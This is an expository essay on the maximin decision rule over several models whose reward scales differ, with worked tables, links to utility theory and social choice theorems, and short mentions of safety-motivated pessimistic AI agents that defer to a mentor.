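# Comparing rewards across models when choosing by the worst expected value

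## What does it mean to choose by the worst expected value over several models?

The maximin rule is used when the decision-maker cannot put probabilities on the possible states of the world. The decision-maker finds the worst result each option could have, then takes the option whose worst result is best. The mathematician Abraham Wald introduced the rule into statistical decision theory in the 1940s. It then spread to engineering, economics, management and operations research, and Sniedovich notes in *Wald's Mighty Maximin* that it still dominates in some fields.

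A small table in the same tutorial illustrates the rule, with three alternatives as rows and five scenarios as columns. Depending on the scenario, the first alternative pays 5, 4, 4, 6 or 9 dollars, the second 8, 9, 7, 1 or 2, and the third 8, 8, 3, 7 or 5. The lowest payoffs are 4, 1 and 3, so the rule selects the first alternative, even though it pays the most in only one scenario. Sniedovich puts every payoff in US dollars for simplicity, but the rule needs a common unit because finding the lowest number in a row means comparing entries from different columns. Without one, it makes no sense to call 4 in one column lower than 6 in another. This becomes a serious difficulty when the columns are hypotheses about an environment and each hypothesis has its own way of scoring what happens.

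### Models, policies and values

Here, a *model* is a hypothesis about the environment that gives the probabilities of what happens next for each action the decision-maker might take. A *policy* is a rule for acting in every situation that could come up. A *reward function* assigns a number to each step of what happens, with higher numbers better. Running a policy in a model produces a probability distribution over histories, each with a total reward. The policy's *value* under the model is the probability-weighted average of those totals. The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each action in each state. Many papers also discount later rewards so that they count for less.

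Write Vm(π) for the value of policy π under model m, Π for the set of available policies and M for the set of models. The maximin rule is then to choose the policy that attains

max over π in Π of [ min over m in M of Vm(π) ].

Choosing by the worst expected value means computing each policy's expected value under every model, scoring the policy by the lowest of those values, and choosing the policy with the highest score.

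The decision-maker first averages a policy's total reward within each model, then takes the minimum across models. Suppose that under some model a policy has a 60% chance of a total reward of 10 and a 40% chance of 2.5. Its value under that model is 7, so the comparison across models uses 7 rather than 2.5. The decision-maker is therefore pessimistic about which model is correct, but not about luck within each model.

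Two models and three policies are enough to show most of what can go wrong:

| Policy | V1 | V2 | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| C | 7 | 6 | 6 |

Someone certain of model 1 would choose A, and someone certain of model 2 would choose B, but the maximin rule picks C. A model is *binding* at a policy if it gives that policy its lowest expected value. Model 2 is binding at A and C, and model 1 is binding at B. So the rule ranks B above A by comparing a 3 from model 1 with a 2 from model 2, and C scores 6 only because 6 under model 2 counts as less than 7 under model 1.

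From here on, "policy" means a deterministic policy, one that never chooses at random, unless randomising is mentioned explicitly. Under a single model, some deterministic policy is always among the best, but with several models a randomised policy can have a higher worst expected value than any deterministic one. In the example, choosing C with probability 6/7 and B with probability 1/7 gives an expected value of 45/7, about 6.43, under both models, while C alone guarantees only 6. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024), a survey of planning with uncertain probabilities, lists randomised policies with memory of the past as the kind that a finite set of models requires in general. Deterministic policies are simpler to carry out and to reason about, and restricting attention to them does not lessen the problem of units.

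### How much a utility number means

If rewards are dollars, the numbers have a unit that anyone can check. But a reward function often only records somebody's preferences as numbers, and then the numbers have no meaning beyond what those preferences determine.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the standard account of expected utility in the 1940s. It concerns preferences over lotteries, which are lists of outcomes with probabilities. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) sets out the four axioms. First, the decision-maker can compare any two lotteries. Second, the comparisons are transitive. Third, if one lottery is at least as good as a second, and the second is at least as good as a third, then some mixture of the first and third is exactly as good as the second. Fourth, mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same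 proportions, does not change the preference between them. Preferences satisfy these axioms exactly when they rank all lotteries by the expected value of some utility function u. This function is unique up to a *positive affine transformation*: au + b gives the same ranking for any positive number a (the scale factor) and any number b (the offset), and no other function does.

Replacing a utility function u with au + b, where a is positive, leaves the ranking of lotteries unchanged, because the expectation of au + b is a times the expectation of u, plus b. These are the only changes that preserve the ranking, which follows from how Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh construct a utility function. They assign any number to the best outcome and any lower number to the worst. For an outcome x in between, there is a probability p at which the decision-maker is indifferent between having x for certain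 and a lottery that yields the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. The utility of x must then be p times the utility of the best outcome plus (1 − p) times that of the worst. Since the preferences determine p, only the utilities of the best and worst outcomes can be chosen freely, and choosing them is equivalent to choosing a and b.

Other transformations change some preferences between gambles, even if they keep the outcomes in order. Suppose three outcomes have utilities 0, 0.6 and 1. The middle outcome is better than a fair coin toss between the other two, which is worth 0.5. Squaring the utilities keeps the outcomes in the same order, but the middle one is now worth 0.36, less than the coin toss, which is still worth 0.5. Preferences therefore determine how large one gap in utility is relative to another on the same scale, but not the utility number of any single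 outcome.

Rewards collected over time have the same freedom of scale and offset. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) apply the theorem to an agent's histories of observations and actions. They add a fifth axiom, on how the strength of preference between two histories changes when the same step precedes both, and derive a reward function that is unique up to a positive scale factor. The offset is fixed only because they set the utility of the empty history to 0.

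Potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from state s to state s′, can also introduce an offset. Here Φ is any function of the state and γ is the discount factor. Over a whole history the added terms cancel except for −Φ of the starting state, so every policy's value shifts by the same amount, as *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) shows that, in a fixed environment, two reward functions rank all policies the same way exactly when they differ by some combination of potential shaping, positive scaling, and redistributing reward among an action's possible next states without changing the action's expected reward. This redistribution doesn't affect values, so the values given by two such reward functions can differ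 only by a scale factor and an offset.

### One reward function or several

Suppose first that all the models share one utility function over histories and differ only in how the world responds. Multiplying that function by a positive number a and adding b then changes every column of the table in the same way. Each policy's worst value goes from min(V1, V2) to a·min(V1, V2) + b, so the policies keep their order and the maximin choice stays the same. This holds because a unit of value is the same in every model, even though the decision-maker may not know what it amounts to.

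In a robust Markov decision process, as Suilen and colleagues define it, the reward function is fixed and the transition probabilities can lie anywhere in an uncertainty set. For example, the chance that an action leads to a given state might be anything from 0.1 to 0.9. The agent plans as if an opponent, conventionally called nature, will pick the least favourable probabilities in the set. When the set is a finite list of environments, Suilen and colleagues require the environments to "share the same states, actions, and reward function".

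Wald's own problem also had a single scale. In *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950), Wald considers an experimenter who does not know which probability distribution generated the data but has one loss function for every combination of distribution and decision. The risk of a procedure under a given distribution is its expected loss plus the expected cost of experimenting. The minimax procedure minimizes the highest risk, which is the maximin rule with the signs reversed. Wald thought this reasonable, in general, when no prior distribution over the possibilities exists or the experimenter does not know it. He also remarked that when errors have completely different kinds of consequences, such as loss of life and loss of money, it may be desirable to bound one part of the risk. Such a bound needs no exchange rate between the two.

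The unit problem arises in the other kind of model set, where each model has its own reward function. Each column of the table then has its own a and b, and the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not relate one column's pair to another's. Multiplying all the V1 figures by ten and leaving V2 alone preserves every preference within each model, but it can change the maximin choice.

Steimle, Ahluwalia and colleagues define such sets of models in *Decomposition Methods for Solving Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Models*. The models share states, actions and decision times, but each has its own rewards, transition probabilities and starting distribution. A decision-maker may have several plausible models because the parameters come from data or expert opinion. They consider maximin, a weighted average of the values and a few other objectives. Each model is easy to solve alone, but under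 every objective a single policy has to serve for all of them, which makes the problem harder. The weighted version is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large instance in reasonable time. The definition places no condition on how the reward units of different models relate, though money would be an obvious common unit for the machine maintenance problem on which Steimle and colleagues base their tests.

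Research on the safety of artificial agents also uses this rule. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) use it to design an idealised learner that avoids causing novel disasters. The agent starts with a prior over a countable set of world-models and updates it by Bayes' rule. At each step it takes the most probable models, in order, until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β, such as 0.95, and follows the policy with the highest minimum value across those models. Raising β includes more models and makes the agent more pessimistic. Because pessimism discourages exploration, the agent can also defer to a mentor, either a human or a policy already known to be safe. It defers when a comparison based on its current beliefs, plus some random noise, suggests that the mentor would earn much more, and whenever its own best worst-case value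 is 0.

Choosing by the worst expected value over several models is less pessimistic than some earlier methods. Cohen and Hutter mention a 1994 method that maximised the worst possible return even in a fully known environment, and experiments from 2003 in which such extreme pessimism did more harm than good. In theory, their own agent's value eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and the probability that it consults the mentor falls to zero.

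The world-models generate rewards as well as observations, so two models can predict identical observations and still disagree about reward. The main safety proof depends on this. For any event that has not yet happened and is simple enough, in a precise computational sense, for the model set to cover, the set includes a model that matches the true environment until the event occurs and gives a reward of 0 forever afterwards. While that model is in the collection, any policy that would trigger the event at the next step has a minimum value of 0, so the agent either prefers another policy or calls the mentor. By setting β close enough to 1, the designer can make the probability that the agent is never the first to cause the event as high as they like.

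The proof requires 0 to be the bottom of the scale in every model. Cohen and Hutter ensure this by limiting all rewards to the range from 0 to 1 and assuming that the rewards the agent observes stay above some positive amount. Their models share units because they all predict the same reward signal, but many sets of reward functions have no such common signal.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes a more recent agent that maximises expected value over a single probability-weighted mixture of models, instead of taking the minimum over models. The agent is cautious because the mixture allows for rewards as low as −L, where L is large, even though true rewards lie between 0 and 1. An agent used to good rewards therefore has little to gain from trying something new and a great deal to lose. Ebtekar and Cohen consider this approach simpler than taking the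 worst case over world-models. They also prove a rate at which the agent catches up with its best mentor, whereas the older result held only in the limit.

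## Why does changing one model's units change the choice?

Suppose the values of policies A, B and C are in dollars. Converting the whole table to cents multiplies every entry by 100. The lowest values become 200, 300 and 600, and the maximin rule still picks C. Now suppose someone converts only model 2's column. A then has values of 10 and 200, B has 3 and 900, and C has 7 and 600. The lowest values are 10, 3 and 7, so the rule picks A, even though the ranking of the policies under each model and the predictions about the world haven't changed.

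If the table mixed dollars and cents, someone would soon notice the mistake. But when the numbers only record preferences, neither version of the table is more correct than the other.

### Changing every model together

In *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, Eysenbach and Levine (2019) prove that a change common to all models is harmless. They study reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to collect reward. Given one environment and a set of reward functions, they seek the policy whose lowest expected total reward over the set is highest. They describe this as a game in which one player chooses the policy and an adversary chooses the reward function.

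Their lemma concerns multiplying every reward function in the set by the same positive number b and adding the same constant k to every reward. If each run lasts T steps, every value V becomes bV + kT, so the policies keep their order, just as they do when all the models share one utility function. This requires T to be the same for every policy. If some policies could end a run early, adding a constant at each step would favour long runs or short ones, which could change the ranking even under a single reward function.

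The proof takes b outside the minimum, which requires b to be the same in every model. This step is impossible when the factors differ between models. For example, min(V1, 100·V2) is not a multiple of min(V1, V2), and the two can rank policies differently.

A cautious decision-maker can't handle the unknown units by treating them as one more uncertainty, putting every possible rescaling into the set, and taking the minimum over all of them. The offset can be as negative as one likes, so every policy's worst value is unboundedly low and the rule can no longer tell policies apart. Eysenbach and Levine warn that their lemma does not make a policy robust to all the transformed sets at once, and for this reason no policy could be.

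Their main result provides an example of rescaling only part of a problem. They prove that maximum entropy reinforcement learning, which maximises expected reward plus a bonus for choosing actions unpredictably, is equivalent to maximising the worst-case expected reward over a particular set of reward functions. Each function adds −log q(a) to the original reward for action a, where q is any probability distribution over the actions that an adversary might choose. In their small example, two actions have rewards of 2 and 1. The best policy chooses actions in proportion to the exponentials of their rewards, so it takes the first action about 73% of the time. Doubling every function in the set doesn't change that figure. Doubling only the original rewards, to 4 and 2, raises it to about 88%, because the −log q(a) terms are now half as large relative to the rewards.

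### Changing one model alone

If we multiply V2 by a positive number c and leave V1 unchanged, the worst value becomes the lower of 10 and 2c for A, the lower of 3 and 9c for B, and the lower of 7 and 6c for C.

| c | A | B | C | Maximin choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 2.25 | 1.5 | B |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | C |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 7 | C |
| 4 | 8 | 3 | 7 | A |
| 10 | 10 | 3 | 7 | A |

The rule picks B when c is below 0.5, C when c is between 0.5 and 3.5, and A when c is above 3.5. The choice changes from B to C where 6c = 3, and from C to A where 2c = 7.

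Adding an offset d to every V2 value can also change the choice. If V1 and the scale of V2 stay the same, the worst values are min(10, 2 + d) for A, min(3, 9 + d) for B and min(7, 6 + d) for C. The rule picks B when d is below −3, C when d is between −3 and 5, and A when d is above 5.

The rule can therefore choose any of the three policies, even though neither model's preferences change. More generally, the right scale factors and offsets can make the rule choose any policy that no other policy beats under every model.

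### Why averaging responds the other way

If someone gives the two models equal probability and maximises the average value, adding an offset d to V2 doesn't change their choice, because it adds d/2 to every policy's average. Multiplying V2 by a scale factor c can change the choice, but it shifts it in the opposite direction from choosing by the worst expected value. The averages are then (10 + 2c)/2 for A, (3 + 9c)/2 for B and (7 + 6c)/2 for C.

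| Rule | Low c | Intermediate c | High c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | B, below 0.5 | C | A, above 3.5 |
| Equal average | A, below 0.75 | C | B, above 4/3 |

Policy A is best under model 1, and policy B is best under model 2. Scaling up model 2's rewards therefore helps B under averaging but helps A under maximin.

Under averaging, the choice depends on how much the value under each model changes when one policy replaces another. Replacing A with B loses 7 under model 1 and gains 7c under model 2, so B has the higher average when c is large. Under maximin, the size of that gain matters only if model 2 is where the policy does worst. As c grows, model 2's values rise above model 1's, and once a value is no longer a policy's lowest, raising it further doesn't change the policy's score. At c = 4, B is worth 36 and C is worth 24 under model 2, but their scores are still their model 1 values,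 3 and 7.

A scale factor has a simple interpretation under averaging, because it acts like a change of prior. If the models have probabilities p1 and p2, multiplying V2 by c produces the same ranking as leaving V2 alone and changing the probability of model 2 to

p2c / (p1 + p2c).

When the two models are equally probable, tripling V2 therefore has the same effect on the averager's choice as raising model 2's probability to 3/4. The averager picks A when model 2's effective probability is below 3/7, B when it is above 4/7, and C in between.

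Economists encounter the same fact when they try to infer people's beliefs from their choices. If the utility of an outcome can depend on the state of the world, they cannot use choices alone to separate how likely a person thinks a state is from how much is at stake in it. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022) shows that if a person's preferences satisfy certain axioms, any belief that gives every state a positive probability can represent them, provided the utilities are rescaled to match. It is enough to divide each state's utility function by its assigned probability, which then cancels in the expectation. *The shape of incomplete preferences* describes scale factors that vary by state as having "exactly the same effects as beliefs".

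The effect also arises in training language models with several rewards. One common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, generates a group of outputs and scores each by how far its reward is from the group's average. *MO-GRPO* (2025) considers a reward that is the sum of two others. If one reward is higher for the first output, the other is higher for the second, and the sum is higher for the first, then rescaling the two rewards by some pair of positive factors makes the sum higher for the second, with no change to the outputs. Similarly, A is better than C by 3 under model 1 and worse by 4c under model 2, so A has the higher sum whenever c is below 0.75.

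### Gains, losses and the position of zero

All the values so far have been positive, so multiplying them by a c greater than 1 raises them. If the values are losses, written as negative numbers, multiplying one model's values by the same c lowers them and makes that model more likely to supply the minimum.

Subtracting 11 from every value in both columns gives −1 and −9 for A, −8 and −2 for B, and −4 and −5 for C. Both models get the same offset, so C still wins, with a worst value of −5. Multiplying V2 by 100 then makes the worst values −900 for A, −200 for B and −500 for C, so B wins. When all the values were positive, the same multiplication made A win.

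Subtracting 5 instead gives a third pattern, in which C wins for every positive c. The values become 5 and −3 for A, −2 and 4 for B, and 2 and 1 for C. Only C is positive under both models, so its worst value stays positive whatever positive value c takes, while the worst values of A and B stay negative.

| Subtracted from all values first | Low c | Intermediate c | High c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | B, below 0.5 | C | A, above 3.5 |
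| 5 | C | C | C |
| 11 | A, below 4/9 | C | B, above 1.6 |

Subtracting 11 from both models' values never changes the choice by itself, but it changes the effect of rescaling model 2 later. Multiplying V2 − 11 by 100 gives 100·V2 − 1,100, whereas V1 has fallen by only 11. Model 2 therefore ends up 1,089 lower relative to model 1 than if the original V2 had been multiplied by 100. As a result, a designer who writes rewards as costs avoided and one who writes them as costs incurred can start with the same choice, but the same rescaling can move the first toward the option that is best under model 1 and the second toward the option that is best under model 2.

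### The least favourable prior

If the decision-maker can randomise, maximin is closely related to averaging. If model 1 has probability w, the average values in the original table are 2 + 8w for A, 9 − 6w for B and 6 + w for C. An averager picks the option with the highest average. Suppose an opponent chooses w to make that highest average as low as possible. The opponent would choose w = 3/7, where B and C tie at 45/7 and A averages 38/7.

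Statisticians call this the *least favourable prior*. Hoff (2013) explains it in the lecture notes *Minimax estimation* with the same kind of contest, in which the statistician picks a procedure and an adversary picks the prior. The least favourable prior is the one under which the statistician's best result is worst.

Under any prior, a policy's lowest value across the models is at most its average. At w = 3/7, no policy averages more than 45/7, so no policy, randomised or not, can guarantee more than that. The earlier mixture of 6/7 C and 1/7 B guarantees exactly 45/7, so it is the best randomised policy. Hoff proves the general version for risks, which are expected losses. If a procedure minimises average risk under some prior, and that average equals its highest risk, then the procedure is minimax and the prior is least favourable.

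The best randomised policy is therefore also a best policy for someone who averages across the models using the least favourable prior. But this prior depends on the units, whereas an ordinary averager keeps the same prior when the units change.

At c = 4, model 1's probability under the least favourable prior rises from 3/7 to 16/19, or about 0.84, because the opponent moves probability away from the model whose values have become large. The best randomised policy is now A with probability 17/19 and C with probability 2/19, which guarantees an expected value of 184/19, or about 9.68. If that probability had stayed at 3/7, B would have had the highest average by a wide margin, at about 21.9.

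The change in the probabilities more than offsets the scale factor. Giving a probability of 3/19 to four times V2 is equivalent to giving the original V2 a weight of 12/19, against 16/19 for V1. Model 2's share of the total weight in the original units is therefore 3/7, down from 4/7 before the scaling, so multiplying its values by four has reduced its influence on the choice.

Above c = 5, the least favourable prior puts all its weight on model 1, and the best policy is to choose A. Even with randomising, the choice depends on units, but it changes more gradually. The probability of choosing A rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as c goes from 7/6 to 5, whereas without randomising it jumps from 0 to 1 at c = 3.5.

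The same dependence appears in a standard statistics problem: estimating θ, the probability that a coin lands heads, from X heads in n tosses. Each possible θ is a model and each estimator is a policy. Hoff derives the minimax estimator under squared error loss, (X + √n/2)/(n + √n). For 100 tosses this is (X + 5)/110, so a coin that never lands heads gets an estimate of about 0.045. The least favourable prior is concentrated around θ = 1/2, because coins close to fair are the hardest to estimate.

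Dividing the squared error by θ(1 − θ) multiplies every loss for a given θ strictly between 0 and 1 by the same number, so it cannot change which of two estimators is better for that coin. But the multiplier varies between coins, from 4 at θ = 0.5 to about 101 at θ = 0.01. The minimax estimator becomes X/n, which gives 0 when there are no heads, and a uniform prior replaces the one centred on 1/2. Because these are losses, enlarging them for very biased coins gives those coins more influence, just as multiplying V2 by 100 did after 11 was subtracted.

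### When one model decides alone

If one model's value is below the others' for every available policy, the minimum is always that model's value. The maximin rule then picks the policy with the highest value under that model. Reversing the other models' rankings of the policies wouldn't affect the choice, as long as their values stayed higher.

In the example, model 1 gives the lowest value for every policy when c is at least 5, and model 2 does when c is at most 1/3. Adding 8 or more to V2 also makes model 1 the lowest for every policy, and subtracting 6 or more does the same for model 2. If the list of policies is finite, some offset will do this for any given model. The choice can settle before one model is lowest for every policy. A already wins at c = 4, even though model 2 still gives the lowest value for A.

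Eysenbach and Levine use the same fact to show that their agent is more robust than it first appears. They enlarge their set of reward functions by adding, for each one, every version that is higher by a constant. The adversary never chooses the additions, so the minimum stays the same and the policy's guarantee covers the larger set. This is useful if the added functions describe easier situations. But if a function is higher only because of an arbitrary offset, the decision-maker loses whatever information it contained about which policies are better.

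According to Puppe and Schlag (2006), a central objection to maximin is that it focuses on the state with the lowest payoffs, however low they are. They show that when some states always have lower payoffs than all the others, a rule that ignores those states can satisfy the axioms normally used to justify maximin.

If losses grow without limit across models, every option can tie under the rule. Hoff considers estimating the mean of a normal distribution whose variance σ² is unknown. The average of n observations has a risk of σ²/n, which has no upper limit if σ² has none. Every other estimator also has an infinite maximum risk, so they all tie, even absurd ones. Assuming that σ² is at most some known number M makes the sample average minimax, with a maximum risk of M/n. Hoff prefers to divide the squared error by σ², which makes the sample average minimax without any limit on the variance.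 This again gives each model its own scale factor, and here it means that the estimators no longer all tie.

Scales can also distort how an AI system divides its effort. Suppose its designers do not know which of several utility functions is correct, so they have it maximise the minimum over all of them, hoping it will not do badly by any. One objection is that a function offset far below the others would take up all of the system's attention and resources.

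Suppose a system has 10 hours to divide between two tasks, and each hour on a task adds 1 to that task's utility function. If both functions start at 0, the best split is 5 hours each. If the second function starts at −4, the second task gets 7 hours and the first gets 3. If it starts at −10 or lower, the second task gets all 10. Setting every function to 0 at the status quo removes the offset but not the difference in scale. If an hour on the second task adds only 0.25 to its function, that task still gets 8 of the 10 hours.

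## Which comparisons between models does each decision rule need?

*Information and invariance in normative choice* (Sen, 1986) suggests assessing principles of choice, including those for choice under uncertainty, by what information they need and what they exclude. Social choice theory, which studies how to combine several people's preferences into one ranking, has a well-developed version of this approach. To apply it here, we replace each person with a model and each option for society with a policy.

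Hedden and Nebel's *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types* (2024) makes a similar substitution for any judgement with several dimensions, such as how democratic a country is or which action to choose when unsure which moral theory is correct. Such a substitution doesn't change the mathematics, but it may change the reasons for accepting the axioms.

### What can change without affecting the ranking

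d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, imagine a planner who has a utility function for each person and wants to rank three or more options. An *invariance axiom* specifies which changes to the utility numbers carry no information, and requires the ranking to stay the same after any of them. With models in place of persons, their six axioms are:

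| Assumption about the values | Changes that must not affect the ranking | What is comparable across models |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinal, non-comparable | A separate increasing function for each model | Nothing |
| Cardinal, non-comparable | A separate scale factor and offset for each model | Nothing |
| Common origin, free scales | One offset for all models, a separate scale factor for each | Nothing, as it turns out |
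| Common scale, free offsets | One scale factor for all models, a separate offset for each | Gains |
| Common ordinal scale | One increasing function for all models | Levels |
| Full comparability | One scale factor and one offset for all models | Levels and gains |

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem gives only the second row.

The more changes an axiom covers, the less information a rule can use. Suppose there are three policies and two models, with no ties. If values are ordinal and non-comparable, each model can order the policies in 6 ways, so a rule can distinguish 36 cases. If levels are comparable, all six values belong to a single ordering, so a rule can distinguish 720 cases. d'Aspremont and Gevers (2002), in *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, liken non-comparable values to separate contour maps that show which way is up. With comparable levels, one can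 also tell whether a point on one map is higher than a point on another.

### Sums need gains and minimums need levels

In the running example, A has values of 10 and 2, B has 3 and 9, and C has 7 and 6. Adding the same offset to every V2 value leaves the ranking by sums unchanged, but a large enough offset changes the maximin choice from C to A, as the previous section showed.

Squaring every value in the table has the opposite effect. Since all the values are positive, squaring keeps them in the same order across both columns. The lowest values become 4, 9 and 36, so C still wins under maximin. The sums change from 12, 12 and 13 to 104, 90 and 85, so the option with the highest sum changes from C to A.

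Three further axioms help to compare the rules:

- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives* requires the ranking of two policies to depend only on the values of those two.
- The *strong Pareto principle* requires a policy to rank higher if it is at least as good as another under every model and better under at least one.
- *Anonymity* requires the ranking to stay the same if the models swap their columns of values.

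All the rules in the next table satisfy independence. *Leximin* refines maximin by comparing the lowest values first, then the second-lowest if those are equal, and so on.

| Rule | Valid with no comparability | Valid with comparable gains only | Valid with comparable levels only | Anonymity | Strong Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sum | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sum with unequal positive weights | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
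| Maximin | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Leximin | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One model decides | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Only if other models break ties |

All five rules are valid under full comparability. Maximin fails the strong Pareto principle because it ignores everything above the lowest value. For example, it ranks values of 10 and 2 equal to values of 7 and 2, while leximin ranks the first pair higher.

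d'Aspremont and Gevers prove that the equal sum is the only rule that satisfies independence, strong Pareto, anonymity and invariance to free offsets. If levels are comparable instead of gains, they obtain leximin by adding two conditions. One rules out leximax, which gives priority to the highest value in the same way that leximin gives priority to the lowest. The other is *separability*, which requires a model that gives every policy the same value to have no effect on the ranking. The equal sum satisfies both of these conditions too, so the two rules differ only in which comparisons they use.

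Maximin violates separability. If a third model gives every policy a value of 1, all three policies in the example tie with a lowest value of 1. Leximin then compares the second-lowest values and still picks C.

Roberts (2006) explains in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach* that, without anonymity, comparable gains also allow weighted sums. When the models are hypotheses, the weights can be probabilities. The axioms don't determine the weights, so the decision-maker must get them elsewhere. With comparable levels and no anonymity, the rule scores each policy by its value under a single model. The choice of model can depend on the models' names, on how their values for that policy rank, or on both.

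Even full comparability leaves little room for compromise between the sum and the minimum. Roberts considers a rule that treats the values (10, 10) as exactly as good as (8, 14). Applying the same scale factor and offset to every value can turn (8, 14) into (9, 12) or (6, 18) while leaving (10, 10) unchanged, so the rule must treat all four pairs as equally good. It can't be more cautious about large gaps between models than about small ones, because the size of a gap depends on the unit. Roberts adds that if the rule must also satisfy separability, it can only focus on the worst-off, the best-off or the total.

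### Without comparability, one model decides

Arrow's impossibility theorem, published in 1951, covers the case where nothing is comparable. In d'Aspremont and Gevers's version, any rule that satisfies independence and strong Pareto in this case is dictatorial. For models, this means that a single model always determines the ranking of two options when their expected values under it differ, and the other models can only break ties.

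For two models, the proof starts from independence and strong Pareto, which together imply that the ranking of two policies depends only on their values under each model. If each model's scale factor and offset can be chosen freely, any two different values under one model can become any other two values in the same order. The rule can therefore use only which policy is better under each model, not by how much.

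When one policy is better under model 1 and another is better under model 2, the rule must always follow model 1's ranking, always follow model 2's, or always rank the two policies equally. An example rules out the third option. Suppose policy A has values of 10 and 2 under the two models, B has 3 and 9, and C has 4 and 10. A would tie with both B and C, so B and C would have to tie with each other. But C is better than B under both models, so a tie between them would violate Pareto. The rule must therefore follow the same model's ranking in every such case. Arrow's theorem extends this result to any finite number of models.

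d'Aspremont and Gevers prove that, given independence, non-comparable cardinal values are no more useful than non-comparable ordinal ones. Cardinal values show how large one gain is relative to another within the same model. Under model 1, for example, moving from B to C gains 4 and moving from C to A gains 3. But comparing these gains takes three policies, and under independence a rule can use only two at a time. Regret and range normalisation violate independence because both use the values of other available policies, so the result doesn't apply to them.

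Under maximin, one model can also determine the choice alone because its values happen to be lowest, and changing the units can then make a different model determine it. Changing the units can't do this under the theorem, because the rule itself always favours one particular model, though the theorem doesn't specify which.

### A common origin and a fixed zero

d'Aspremont and Gevers's Theorem 1 shows that a common origin with free scales, where all the models share one offset but their units differ, is no better than having no comparability at all. This is because two changes that each use a common offset can combine into a change with different offsets.

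For example, the following steps add 9 to V2 and leave V1 alone:

| Step | V1 for A, B, C | V2 for A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10, 3, 7 | 2, 9, 6 |
| Divide V2 by 10, then add 1 to both | 11, 4, 8 | 1.2, 1.9, 1.6 |
| Multiply V2 by 10, then subtract 1 from both | 10, 3, 7 | 11, 18, 15 |

Each step uses the same offset for both models and a separate scale factor for each, so the axiom requires the ranking to stay the same at every step. A rule that satisfies the axiom must therefore give the same ranking when 9 is added to V2 alone. The general proof extends this to any combination of offsets and scale factors. If the rule also satisfies independence and strong Pareto, it is again dictatorial.

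This argument works only if we can move the common origin. If zero has a fixed meaning, such as no change from the status quo, only the scale factors can vary, and the second step above is no longer allowed. We can then meaningfully say that a policy is above zero under both models. This is why C won for every scale factor in the earlier example where only C had positive values under both models.

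But a fixed zero isn't enough for a satisfactory ranking if values can be positive or negative. Weymark and Tsui (1997) proved that, over all possible values, the only continuous rankings that satisfy weak Pareto and stay the same when each model's values are multiplied by a separate positive factor are dictatorial. Weak Pareto requires one policy to rank above another if it is better under every model. Continuity means that small enough changes in the values can't reverse a strict preference. The dictatorship is stronger than in Arrow's theorem because the other models can't break ties.

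*Strong dictatorship via ratio-scale measurable utilities* (Nebel 2023) gives a simpler proof. With two models, it starts by comparing policies with (0, 0), a policy whose value is 0 under both models. Rescaling each model's values can turn any policy with a positive value under model 1 and a negative value under model 2 into any other policy with the same signs. All such policies must therefore be better than (0, 0), or all must be worse. The same applies to policies with the opposite signs.

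Suppose that both kinds are worse than (0, 0). Then (0, −1) is also worse than (0, 0), because it is worse under both models than (1, −0.5), which is worse than (0, 0). By continuity, (0, −1) is also worse than (−δ, 0) for some small positive δ. In the same way, (−δ, 0) is worse than (0, −ε) for some small positive ε. But multiplying V2 by ε turns (0, −1) into (0, −ε) and leaves (−δ, 0) unchanged, so (0, −ε) must be worse than (−δ, 0), which is a contradiction.

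A parallel argument shows that the two kinds can't both be better than (0, 0). The sign of the value under one of the models therefore always determines the comparison with (0, 0), however small that value is and however large the opposite value is under the other model. Nebel then extends the result to comparisons between any two policies.

If every value is positive, Weymark and Tsui's theorem also allows a weighted product of the values. A fixed zero is therefore much more useful when no policy's value can fall below it.

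### Milnor's axioms for choice under ignorance

Decision theorists have also studied this kind of choice directly, with unknown states of nature in place of persons. Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, compared several rules by their axioms. Seven of those axioms together single out maximin:

| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Ordering | The ranking is complete and transitive |
| Symmetry | The labels of options and states make no difference |
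| Domination | An option that is better in every state ranks higher |
| Continuity | Rankings that hold all along a converging sequence of payoff tables also hold, at least weakly, in the limit |
| Row adjunction | Adding an option does not change how the existing options compare |
| Column duplication | Adding a copy of an existing state changes nothing |
| Convexity | Randomising between two equally good options is at least as good as either |

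*Decision-Making Under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice* (Maskin, 1979) restates these results and includes Milnor's characterisation of the equal sum, which decision theorists call the principle of insufficient reason. The equal sum is the only rule that satisfies ordering, row adjunction, domination, symmetry and *column linearity*. Column linearity means that adding a constant to every payoff in one state doesn't change the ranking, which amounts to ignoring free offsets.

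The two rules differ on column duplication and column linearity. Adding a copy of model 1 to the running example changes the sums from 12, 12 and 13 to 22, 15 and 20, so the policy with the highest sum is now A instead of C. The lowest values stay the same, so maximin's choice does too. But maximin fails column linearity, since adding an offset to V2 can change its choice.

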